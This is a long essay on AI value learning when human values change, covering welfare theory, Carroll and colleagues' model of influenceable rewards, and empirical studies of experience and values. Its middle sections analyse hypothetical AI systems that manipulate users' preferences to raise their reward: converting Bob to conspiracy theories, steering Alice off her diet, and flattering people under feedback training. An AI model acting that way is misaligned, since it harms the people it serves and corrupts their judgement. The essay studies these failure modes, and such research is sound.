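Sobel's dilemma is most damaging if the judge has to rank every pair of lives without error. We can drop that demand, because an account of well-being may leave some comparisons open and still be useful, just as the word "bald" is useful despite its borderline cases. For example, the devout teacher and the secular teacher disagree about prayer, but both would rather not live in the flat above the nightclub.

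Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, takes this approach. He distinguishes people's actual preferences from the informed preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgement, and from the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends theories based on informed preferences and calls the ideal version extreme and untenable. People can be more or less informed, and how much they need to know may depend on the choice. To choose a home, the teacher may need to know about the rent and the noise but not need to have lived a whole life in each place.

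Critics object that people have no consistent set of underlying informed preferences. Fumagalli answers with a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which does not assume one. An option is unambiguously better than another if people never choose the other when both are available. If their choices vary with how the options are presented, the method does not rank the options, unless people have demonstrably misunderstood one. Suppose the most the teacher would pay for the bungalow varies between £600 and £750 a month, depending on how the letting agent describes it. Renting it at £500 is then good for her and renting it at £900 is bad, but the method does not settle whether £700 is good or bad.

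Fumagalli does not apply the method to invented pasts, but we can do so by treating the teacher's pasts A and B as two ways of presenting the choice. The bungalow is then better than a gamble with less than a 0.3 chance of the cottage, and worse than one with more than a 0.8 chance. Between 0.3 and 0.8, the comparison is undecided because the two pasts lead her to choose differently.

This result is sensible for two pasts but gets worse as researchers add more. Each new past can add disagreements but never remove them, so a single eccentric past is enough to leave a comparison unresolved. Bernheim concedes that his approach may not settle much where inconsistent choices are pervasive. Unlimited simulated lives would produce many inconsistent choices, so the researchers would still have to decide which pasts to count. Treating a past as a way of presenting a choice is also questionable, because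 the method is meant for influences that are irrelevant to welfare, and a person's past may well be relevant.

Another suggestion is to compare lives in pairs. The judge gives a life two points for each comparison it wins and one for each that is too close to call. If she can't choose between X and Y or between Y and Z, but is sure that X is better than Z, then X gets three points, Y two and Z one. The 1,024 possible continuations of the teacher's life would need 523,776 comparisons, which is feasible under Shah's assumptions.

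Comparing lives in pairs makes the judge's memory less of a problem, because she can return to any two lives as often as she likes. But it does not give her a neutral standpoint, as the devout and secular lives show. The method works best for a narrower question, such as which life felt more pleasant, because the answer does not depend on what the judge cares about. But the most pleasant life might be a cheerful murderer's, which few people would choose for themselves. The scores can also hide a conflict. In Bykvist's circle of three lives, each life wins once and gets two points, as if all three were equally good.

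### A parliament of possible selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who compared full-information accounts with coherent extrapolated volition in 2013, proposed replacing the single judge with a parliament, adapting an idea of Bostrom's. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing in different ways. Some of these versions would then form the parliament and vote on what should happen to the actual person.

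Each delegate lives only one life, so nobody's memory has to be wiped. The versions can disagree, because the parliament has a procedure for settling disagreements. The delegates can also trade. Suppose the devout delegates care most about keeping the teacher's Sundays free for worship, and the secular ones care most about letting her read whatever she likes. If each side gives way on the point that matters less to it, both do better by their own standards, and nobody has to compare how much the two sides care.

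Some disputes have no such bargain. If the delegates have to vote on whether to bring the teacher up in the faith, the outcome depends on how many seats each side has, and the researchers allocate the seats. Pettigrew's collective of selves has the same problem. Muehlhauser and Williamson raise a related one: if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, most delegates chosen at random would be insane, and they would decide the vote.

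They also accept that no delegate could compare their own life with all the others, so delegates may misjudge what they have missed. A delegate might also have other motives, and vote for whatever would make the actual person most closely resemble the delegate. A parliament whose members have all led splendid lives might still decide that the teacher would be better off dead.

Muehlhauser and Williamson think these flaws might ruin a definition of a person's good, but not necessarily a method of learning about it. A definition has to be right in every case, but a method can be useful despite small errors, like a thermometer that is half a degree out. An AI could use the parliament, or even a judge who lives the lives one after another, as evidence. If changing the order of the lives changed the ratings, researchers could estimate the bias and correct for it, though they would need some idea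 of the correct rating.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch (2005) turned this point into a general challenge. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to keep your watch charged and clean, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Enoch argues that, similarly, we have an obvious reason to prefer informed desires to ignorant ones if they are evidence of what is good for us, but then something other than desire must make things good. If desires themselves make things good, we need a different reason to prefer informed desires to the ones people actually have.

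Sobel (2009) reviews the other reasons Enoch considers. One is that informed desires give more plausible answers. Enoch replies that many theories could fit the plausible answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another is that idealising matches what people do, since we often try to imagine an option more fully before we decide. Enoch thinks this habit is best explained by an implicit belief that there is an independent fact to discover. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that this exception is large, because many of the leading defenders of informed desires, including Railton and Brandt, offered their accounts as revisions of this kind.

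Sobel's own answer is that we give people information so that they know what they are choosing. Careful testers looking for someone's favourite ice cream might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure that the person is equally hungry each time. They can do all this without knowing which flavour will win, so the precautions do not presuppose a right answer. Enoch was not convinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

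Sobel's defence of idealising is compatible with his earlier argument that full information is unworkable, because we can have good reason to want more information even if nobody could have all of it. But his ice-cream test works because the tasters keep their tastes while they sample the flavours. A taster who became a different person with each spoonful would be in the same position as the teacher. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel argued in 1994 that the limitations which full-information accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

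Enoch's question also affects what an AI should do with conflicting records. If something other than desire makes a life good, the devout woman and the secular woman can't both be right about which life is better for the teacher, and further evidence might show which of them is wrong. If their desires make a life good, there may be no mistake to correct, and the AI would only get a more precise measure of their disagreement by running more simulated lives.

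## Treating changing values as the thing to be learned

A precise record of how people's values differ, and which experiences cause the differences, could be useful even if nobody in it is mistaken. Some writers think people have no fixed utility function for an AI to find. They want the AI to learn how values change and to represent which changes are acceptable.

*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, an online discussion of what goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect measure of what we want, includes the argument that there are no "True Values hidden inside people" that better instruments would uncover. To infer values, researchers have to decide what counts as part of the person and what to do if the person says different things at different times. On this view, the AI may as well model the difference between the retired teacher's answers with pasts A and B, since they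 are not two poor measurements of the same quantity.

### Learning how values change

In the 2018 discussion between Dai and Shah, another commenter argued that human values could still be learnable even if different experiences give people different values. If people's starting values come from a known distribution, and experience changes them in ways we can understand, an AI should be able to infer the distribution of values people actually have. The commenter called these assumptions speculative.

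Suppose researchers simulate the lives of many retired people and count how often a year changes their taste for company. With invented figures, they might find:

| Kind of year | Solitary people who come to prefer company | Sociable people who come to prefer solitude | Share who prefer company in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors most days | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Few visitors | 5% | 20% | 20% |

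The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the share stops changing when equal numbers of people change in each direction. A table like this is a law of change. Records made with pasts A and B no longer contradict each other, because both are evidence about the law. The law could also cover people who have not been born yet, whom Shah's method leaves out because it starts from the present person. The researchers would still need a mistake model.

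But the law gives no reason to prefer one result to another. An AI that arranges the teacher's visits can predict that people like her usually end up sociable in a busy house and solitary in a quiet one, but it still has to choose the house. Shah asked, "But what do you optimize then?" The commenter agreed that this was hard, because nobody can reconcile opposite preferences or give everyone the largest share of a limited resource. The best answer the commenter had seen was Eric Drexler's idea of a "Pareto-topia", a future with huge gains by the standards of every value system that people hold. Shah thought that seemed right, but he still considered the search for a single true utility function doomed.

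Drexler's idea would settle some of the teacher's choices. For example, a warmer bungalow with a lower rent is better for her whether she likes company or not. The idea would not settle how many visitors she should have.

### Rewards that change with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this problem into a formal model. They start from an ordinary decision problem with states, actions and rewards, and add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

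R_θ(s, a, s′)

so the same event can have a different reward for each θ. The chance of each next state of the world and of the person is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This second function describes how values change, including how the AI's own actions change them. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows both functions perfectly, much as Shah assumes unlimited data.

They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally wants never to be shown them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want to always be shown them. The original Bob scores each showing at −100, the converted Bob scores it at +100, and one showing is enough to convert him.

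Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0. The AI can show Bob conspiracy theories three times in a row, and the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Showing | Bob when it happens | Scored by Bob at the time | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the final Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | converted | +100 | −100 | +100 |
| 3 | converted | +100 | −100 | +100 |
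| Total | | +100 | −300 | +300 |

An AI that maximises the scores Bob gives at the time of each showing will convert him, because his later scores outweigh his initial dislike. Over n showings the total is −100 + 100(n − 1), which is positive whenever n is greater than 2. The AI converts Bob because he is easier to please afterwards, even though nobody has told it to spread conspiracy theories.

This calculation adds the original Bob's scores to the converted Bob's, so it also assumes that both use the same scale. If 100 on the converted Bob's scale equaled only 5 on the original Bob's, converting him would raise the total only if there were more than 21 showings.

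Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can switch from one set of preferences to another but can't switch back. An AI that maximises current satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch if the person's long-run average reward is higher after it than it could be without it. For example, if the teacher has to stay in the bungalow, the AI gains 0.5 a year by giving her the tastes of past A instead of past B, and over enough years that gain will outweigh any distress the change causes.

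Shorter planning does not reliably prevent this. An AI that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a long campaign, and it may not pursue a change that lowers its immediate reward. But it may still offer clickbait, which gets a click now and makes users trust the system less later. A system that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

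### Eight choices of whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when preferences change:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | The AI changes people to make them easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Any influence is allowed if the person approves in the end |
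| Initial reward | Those the person started with | The AI holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that time without the AI | The AI can't help people improve their preferences beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
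| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Several existing methods resemble one of these objectives. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. The usual training on human feedback resembles final reward, because people compare a model's answers after reading them. A model can therefore do well by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues class both coherent extrapolated volition and Evans and colleagues' method of correcting for biases as privileged reward, because each picks out one set of preferences as the right one.

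Initial reward is less safe than it looks, because an AI that ignores Bob's later preferences can still have a reason to change them. It does protect the original Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and convert him back if he loses interest. Learning his preferences again every year might not help, because each year he would ask for the same thing.

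Initial reward can also lead an AI to change someone against their later wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become and remain a poet. But living as a poet changes what he wants, and he then scores every further step at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original preferences, which he no longer has.

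The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, comes closest to Drexler's suggestion. A policy is unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. ParetoUD picks one of these policies such that any other that is better under one set of preferences is worse under another. It never weighs a gain under one set against a loss under another, so it doesn't need a common scale. It allows some influence on the person's preferences, as long as the person would accept it under every set.

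For Bob, this leaves only doing nothing, because the original Bob objects to every showing. Each new simulated life might reveal another set of preferences that rules out more actions, just as each invented past can leave more comparisons undecided under Bernheim and Rangel's method. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, we should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

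They conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. This does not prove that no better objective exists. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but are too small and artificial to show how often it would fail with real users. They also point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, so an AI might be able to as well.

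### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes what he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution, which gives no single self full control. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, summarise it as a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves.

Suppose the teacher again has to choose between the bungalow and an even chance of the cottage or the flat. All her selves give the flat 0 and the cottage 1, so all of them value the gamble at 0.5. Her past self values the bungalow at 0.2, her present self at 0.4 and her expected future self at 0.8. If their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the bungalow is worth

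0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48

and she should take the gamble. If the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the bungalow is worth 0.58 and she should take that instead.

Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the teacher's past, present and future selves, and her choices do not reveal those weights. If she sets them today, her present self decides how much the others count. At eighty she might set different weights, and the AI would need another rule for combining the two sets. If the designers set them, they decide how much everyone should care about promises made at twenty or regrets expected at ninety.

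The weights also determine when an AI may change someone. If the original Bob has a weight of 0.6 and the converted Bob 0.4, each showing scores −20, so the AI leaves him alone. If the weights are reversed, each showing scores +20. A person deciding for herself can treat her future self as someone she expects to become, but a powerful AI can choose which self she becomes and then count that self's approval.

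### Standards other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, partly because they leave out much of what people's values mean to them, such as the reasons behind a choice. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on them.

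This has some advantages when values change. We expect a piano teacher to be patient and honest and to let the pupil quit. We don't judge the teacher by whether the pupil enjoys every lesson, or by whether the pupil, as an adult, approves of having practised so many scales. An AI tutor could meet similar standards without knowing the pupil's utility function at any age.

The main difficulty is where the standards come from. Piano teachers have had centuries to develop theirs, but nobody has been advised by the same AI for three hundred years. The people who negotiate the standards also have values that change, perhaps under the influence of the AI systems they are regulating. And a standard that requires a tutor to respect a pupil's wishes doesn't settle which wishes to respect if the tutoring changes them.

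In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) keep preferences in the model but want to govern how they develop. They think preferences come in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and general values. All the layers change, and people form them partly through dealings with other people, tools and institutions. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and think Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They point out that schools deliberately shape children's values and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

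Their model tracks a person's beliefs separately from the person's preferences. It also separates what the AI does from how its designers let it present information. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over a whole course of events, but only by policies that satisfy several constraints. One of these is inner coherence. If D is the amount of disagreement between the layers at time t, a policy is allowed only if

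D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later conflict count for less, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. For example, if D is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in three successive months and γ is 0.9, the total is 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.081 = 0.561. A limit of 0.5 would rule that policy out.

Kanwal and Tran imagine someone who works to support a family, but whose long hours begin to harm the family. An AI could restore coherence by helping this person aim for a lower income. But the person would be just as coherent if the AI made them care less about the family, and the formula alone gives no reason to prefer the first solution.

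Another constraint is reflective endorsement. A policy passes if the person, looking back with their final preferences, is not too dissatisfied with how things went. This would protect Derek, who regrets becoming a poet. It wouldn't protect Bob, who ends up a contented conspiracy theorist, so it shares the weakness of the final reward objective. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want people's beliefs to stay grounded in evidence and manipulation to be limited. The first requirement would help Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. The second needs a definition of manipulation, which is difficult to give.

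Another problem is estimating the well-being that the AI tries to improve. Kanwal and Tran define it to include objective aspects of a good life as well as satisfied preferences, and accept that nobody can observe it directly. An AI with a reliable estimate could distinguish good changes from bad ones. But the estimate has to come from what people do and say, so it needs a mistake model as much as ambitious value learning does.

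### Updating the model of a user's values

A more modest proposal is to make sure that an AI notices when someone's values have changed. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. If V is what a user values and M is the assistant's model of those values, the model changes at each step according to

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

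where a larger λ means faster updating. The assistant also influences its user. It acts on its model, and this pulls the user's values towards the model by α(M − V), where α is the strength of the influence.

Suppose the teacher's taste for company, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0 to 1 after she makes a new friend. Her assistant still estimates it at 0 and keeps protecting her quiet evenings. If nothing else influences her, the two equations imply that her taste and the assistant's estimate both settle at λ/(λ + α). If α = 0.3 and the assistant updates slowly, with λ = 0.1, this value is 0.25, so she loses three quarters of her new taste. If λ = 0.9, it is 0.75, so she keeps most of it.

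In the full model, users also influence each other, explore at random and learn from their changing surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues find that a fixed alignment strength can keep individuals and groups from adapting to new conditions, and they recommend a more adaptive approach. They call this danger value lock-in, and it is similar to what happens to Bob under initial reward.

Their simulation has a standard for judging changes in values. At every moment, some set of values suits the environment best, and users do better the closer their own values are to it. This lets the researchers identify what they call trust traps, in which users rely on an assistant because it agrees with them, and both can drift away from what the environment requires while still agreeing. In real life nobody knows the best set of values, and Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical prescriptions.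 They add that resisting what a society rewards may be a moral necessity. Under a dictatorship, for example, the best-adapted values could be those of an informer.

Updating faster also doesn't show why the teacher's values changed. If somebody has deceived her into disliking her sister, an assistant with a high λ will quickly start helping her avoid her sister.

### Growth or manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our verdict even when the mathematics stays the same. Suppose the story is about violin practice instead of conspiracy theories. A boy hates the idea of practising and would veto it even for a future self who loved it. One term of lessons turns him into a musician who is glad of every hour of practice. His scores are identical to those in Bob's table, but many people would think the lessons were good for him. So an AI can't tell growth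 from manipulation by looking only at how the scores change.

The means of persuasion might be better evidence. Bob's case seems worse partly because we assume the material is false. Tomašev and colleagues cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most of us would call this an improvement if the AI gave accurate reasons and manipulation if it invented its evidence, even if people ended up with the same beliefs.

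But someone can be led astray without being told anything false. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her later satisfaction, so it soothes her worries, which is easier than encouraging her to eat well. In the end she asks for fast food and is truly satisfied, though the original Alice would be horrified. The assistant could do all this using only true remarks about how stressful diets are and how many people give them up.

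Alice's first instruction expresses a preference about how her own preferences may change. Carroll and colleagues say their model can't represent such preferences directly, and suggest that adding them might help. But an instruction like Alice's doesn't necessarily settle the matter, because people can have good reasons to withdraw it. If Alice recovered and her doctor told her she could eat what she liked, an assistant that still refused to order her a burger would be unhelpful.

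With unlimited simulated lives, researchers could at least measure the assistant's influence. Suppose they run Alice's next year a thousand times with the assistant and a thousand times without it, and she gives up her diet in 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. The assistant then raised the chance that she would quit by 30 percentage points. A good doctor who told her that the diet was pointless might have raised it by as much.

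## How far lived experience changes values

Researchers can't run a real year of Alice's life a thousand times, so to learn how experience changes people's values, they have to compare people who have lived differently or ask the same people again later. Dai's objection is only as strong as the effect they find. The retired teacher values the bungalow at 0.8 after one invented past and 0.3 after the other. If those values were 0.55 and 0.5 instead, her choices would conflict only over a narrow range of odds, and an AI that ignored the conflict would rarely do her much harm.

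### Beliefs, values and noise

Suppose the teacher chooses the bungalow in March and gambles on the cottage in June, at the same odds. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Her beliefs about the consequences have changed. She has heard that her sister is moving away, so she no longer expects much company at the bungalow.
- Her values have changed. She expects as much company as before but has come to prefer being alone.
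- Her answers are noisy. She finds the two options almost equally good, and in June she was tired.

Only a change in values, not just in beliefs, supports Dai's objection. The variable θ in Carroll and colleagues' model covers both beliefs and preferences, but an AI that acts for the teacher has to separate them. If the rumour about her sister is false, the AI should tell her, but a new taste for solitude may need no correction.

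Economists can separate some beliefs from motives by having people play games for real rewards. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, explain that beliefs about the stranger's reaction should not affect the division, so a generous division suggests altruism or a dislike of inequality. In a trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends to the second, who can then return some of it. How much the first player sends depends on how much they expect to get back, so economists use the amount sent to measure that expectation. The separation is imperfect, since a dictator may also be generous because they believe the stranger is poor.

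### Growing up with falling shares or under communism

People who lived through the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding the stock market. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, tested whether experience has this effect, using surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007. They compared people by the stock returns they had lived through, measured as a weighted average according to *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. People who had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them. According to the summary, the effect of early experiences fades only very slowly.

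But these people were also more pessimistic about future returns, and pessimism alone could produce the whole pattern. In a textbook rule due to the economist Robert Merton, the share of savings that an investor should put into stocks is

μ / (γσ²)

where μ is how much more the investor expects stocks to earn than a safe investment, σ measures how much returns vary, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If μ is 6 per cent, σ is 20 per cent and γ is 3, the investor puts half of her savings into stocks. She will cut this to a quarter if she comes to expect only 3 per cent, which is a change of belief. She will also cut it to a quarter if γ doubles to 6, which is a change of values. Her stated willingness to take risks does not settle which it was, because someone who expects stocks to do badly has good reason to say she would rather not risk her money.

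Researchers also have to compare people of different ages or in different years, because everyone of the same age has lived through the same returns. Such people differ in much else, including their schooling and the wars they remember. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that the economic growth people had experienced predicted whether they owned shares among those who grew up in West Germany, but not among those with a different political upbringing. What people learn from an economic boom may therefore depend on what their teachers told them about capitalism, and researchers who wrote a boom into someone's invented past would have to include that teaching too.

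East and West Germans had a larger difference in experience. From 1945 to 1990, eastern Germany had a communist government that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed a great deal of income. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that, after reunification, East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference remained after they accounted for people's economic incentives, so it was not just that poorer people wanted more help. The difference was largest among older people, who had spent more years under communism. They estimated that the two populations' views would take one to two generations to converge completely.

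That estimate may have been optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that a gap remained 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed considerably. It also gives evidence that parents passed their preferences to children born after reunification. A person can therefore hold values shaped by a system they never lived under, if they grew up with people who did.

Germany's division determined roughly at random who would live under communism, because the border followed military and diplomatic agreements rather than people's politics. But millions of people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who most disliked state control were probably more likely to leave. Some of the gap in values between East and West Germans may therefore come from who stayed.

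Support for redistribution also depends on both values and beliefs. An East German might support it because she cares more about equality, or because she thinks that poverty is usually bad luck and that governments are good at relieving it. The NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions indoctrination in schools as one possible cause, and schools can teach both values and beliefs. The German studies show a large and lasting difference in what people want governments to do, but only part of it may be a difference in what they ultimately care about.

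### War and generosity

Studies of war come closer to separating motives from beliefs because many of them include games. Bauer and colleagues reanalysed 16 studies of people who had lived through wars in places such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Nepal and Georgia. The studies compared people who had suffered or witnessed more violence with others in the same society who had experienced less. Bauer and colleagues combined measures of cooperation, including membership of local groups, trust, voting and behaviour in games, into one index. People with more experience of violence scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher, which is a small effect compared with how much people ordinarily differ.

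The effect was larger in games, at 0.17 to 0.18 standard deviations, and larger still when people played with members of their own village or group, at 0.24 to 0.25. With outsiders it was 0.04, which might be chance. In Sierra Leone, eight years after the violence, victims were 23 percentage points less likely than other people to be selfish towards someone from their own village, but no less likely to be selfish towards someone from a distant village. Young footballers there who had experienced more violence gave more to their teammates and also got more yellow and red cards.

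Trust hardly changed on average. If violence made people more generous without making them more trusting, it probably changed their motives more than their beliefs about other people. But the evidence on trust is imprecise, and other beliefs could still play a part. Bauer and colleagues point out that war destroys savings, so its victims may join local groups because they expect to need their neighbours' help. This is a good explanation of why they attend more meetings, but a weaker one for anonymous gifts, which nobody can repay.

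In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other in the civil war, victims of the violence sent less money than non-victims in a trust game with someone from their own village. The effect was strongest where the opposing sides lived side by side. Victims may have valued cooperation as much as anyone but expected less of it from a partner who might have been a former enemy.

The main weakness of the war studies is that wartime violence doesn't affect people at random. Attackers may target prominent families, who may already be more active in their communities. The least cooperative people may be more likely to die or move away. Researchers have tried to address this by comparing people within the same village, controlling for their wealth before the war, and studying people who were children at the time and so could not have been community leaders. These methods gave fairly similar results,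 but Bauer and colleagues accept that no method removes the problem.

An average can also hide much larger changes. Some survivors become depressed and avoid other people for years, while others say their relationships matter more to them than before. If both happen in the same village, the average may hardly change, even though an AI would have to treat the two groups very differently. The effects did not appear to fade with time, and some studies found them strongest in people who had experienced the violence as children or adolescents.

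### A year with a mentor

A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem. For *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) recruited families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged about seven or eight. From 590 families with low incomes, little education or a single parent, they picked 212 at random and passed their addresses to a mentoring programme. The other 378 were the control group.

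The mentors, mostly university students, each spent about an afternoon a week with a child. Together they cooked, visited the zoo, made things or just talked. On average, a mentored child met their mentor 23 times, for about 92 hours in total.

Kosse and colleagues measured what they call prosociality in three ways. The children played three dictator games with tokens they could exchange for toys, and answered questions about whether they could trust other people. Their mothers reported how considerate and helpful they were in everyday life. After the programme, the children whose families were offered a mentor scored 0.273 standard deviations higher than the control group on the three measures combined. About three quarters of them got a mentor, and for those children the estimated effect was 0.398. Two years later, the children whose families were offered a mentor still scored 0.217 standard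 deviations higher than the control group.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.273 means that the average child in the mentoring group scored higher than about 61 per cent of the control group. The offer of a mentor accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the children's scores. Growing up had a larger effect, as all the children became more prosocial over the next two years, by 0.438 standard deviations on average. Still, 92 hours is a tiny part of a childhood, and an invented past would replace all of it. If other experiences have effects of similar size that add up, which the experiment does not show, two different childhoods could produce very different values.

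This is the best evidence so far that experience changes values as well as beliefs. The children with mentors gave away more in the dictator games, where they had nothing to gain from the other child. They also became more trusting, so their beliefs changed too. Their mothers' reports improved less, and that improvement could be due to chance. The children may have learned what adults approve of rather than come to care more about others, but the interviewers did not know who had a mentor, and every token a child gave away meant a worse toy.

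About 40 per cent of the effect seems to come from contact with an unusually prosocial adult and another 20 per cent from more time in conversation, games and similar activities. These shares depend on statistical assumptions, because only the offer of a mentor was random. The programme did not change the children's patience or willingness to take risks. Mentors hardly differed from the children's mothers in those respects, so the children had little to copy. That makes it doubtful that experience shifts all of a person's values at once. An invented childhood might make the teacher more generous without changing her attitude to risk, depending on whom she remembers growing up with.

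### How settled adults are

Surveys of adults suggest much less change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines whether people who change an answer keep the new one or go back to the old one. It uses the General Social Survey, in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times, about two years apart.

If people keep their changes, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If people have a settled position and sometimes depart from it, the first and second answers are equally good evidence of that position. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer, y₃, from the first two:

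E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

E stands for the expected value, α and β fit the prediction to the data, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. Suppose a man first answers 2 on a scale of agreement from 1 to 5, and then 4. With α = 0 and β = 1, the prediction is 4 if φ is 1, so the change lasts. If φ is 0.5, the prediction is 3, halfway between his two answers. One man's answers could easily be misleading, so Kiley and Vaisey estimate φ from everyone's answers to a question.

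Of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, about 40 per cent showed no lasting change in people's answers, and most of the others showed only weak signs of it. Lasting change was more common among young adults, and it was more often in something public, such as going to church, than in a private attitude.

In a second test, reported in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) compared how well models of settled positions and lasting change fitted all three answers. They had 536 sets of data because most questions appeared in three separate panels. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of the sets and the lasting-change model in 16 per cent, and the rest were unclear. Only three questions, about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home, pointed to lasting change in every panel. The gun question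 is a useful check on the method, since someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later.

For questions about civil liberties, gender and trust in other people, settled positions fitted better in 86 to 91 per cent of the sets, but lasting change appeared in half the sets about religious behaviour. Going to church less often could result from a loss of faith, a new job with Sunday shifts or a move to another town, so a lasting change in behaviour may not be a change in values.

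The method is good at separating lasting changes from temporary ones and from slips, but it cannot determine whether a lasting change is in someone's beliefs or values, or how many people changed. For example, if two people in a hundred converted to a new view of gender roles, the settled model might still fit best.

The panels were also short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that longer panels do find changes after major life transitions. Most adults do not marry, emigrate or have a first child in a given four-year period, so a short panel mostly measures people whose lives are stable, which may partly explain why their attitudes are stable too. The panels are therefore weak evidence about how a person would change in a city where nobody has worked for two hundred years.

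Vaisey and Kiley conclude that most of the attitudes they studied settle before adulthood. Together with the mentoring experiment, this suggests that an invented childhood is the most dangerous part of a constructed history, because experience seems to matter most in childhood. It also supports Shah's suggestion of starting from the present person, at least for older people and familiar circumstances. But it does not prove that early experience settled these attitudes. Genes may also contribute, and to the extent that they do, the teacher would have had similar values after either childhood.

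### Choosing between the same patients again

Adults with settled positions can still give different answers to the same question from one day to the next. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with moral choices. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these pairs came up twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that people would not just remember their answers.

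The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, they chose differently from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most consistent when one patient was better in seven of eight respects, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided.

This measure of stability ignores the order of the answers. Someone who picks patient A eight times and then patient B twice scores 0.8, and so does someone who makes the same ten choices in a random order. The first pattern looks like a change of mind, while the second looks like two slips.

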